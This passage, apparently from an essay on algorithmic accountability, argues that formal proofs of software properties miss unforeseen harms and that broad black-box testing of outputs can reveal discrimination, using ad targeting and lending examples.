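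Proofs are least useful against harms that nobody has foreseen, because someone has to specify a property before a provider can prove it. For example, few people would ask an advertising company to prove that it did not show more nursing school advertisements to gay men, but researchers found that pattern by comparing outputs. Kroll and colleagues criticize black-box testing but agree that tests on a broad set of inputs can help reveal some kinds of discrimination. If a consumer group finds a gap in approvals between men and women from refusal letters, it can demand a proof that the lender's software ignored sex. If the lender provides one, the group can check whether postcodes explain the gap.
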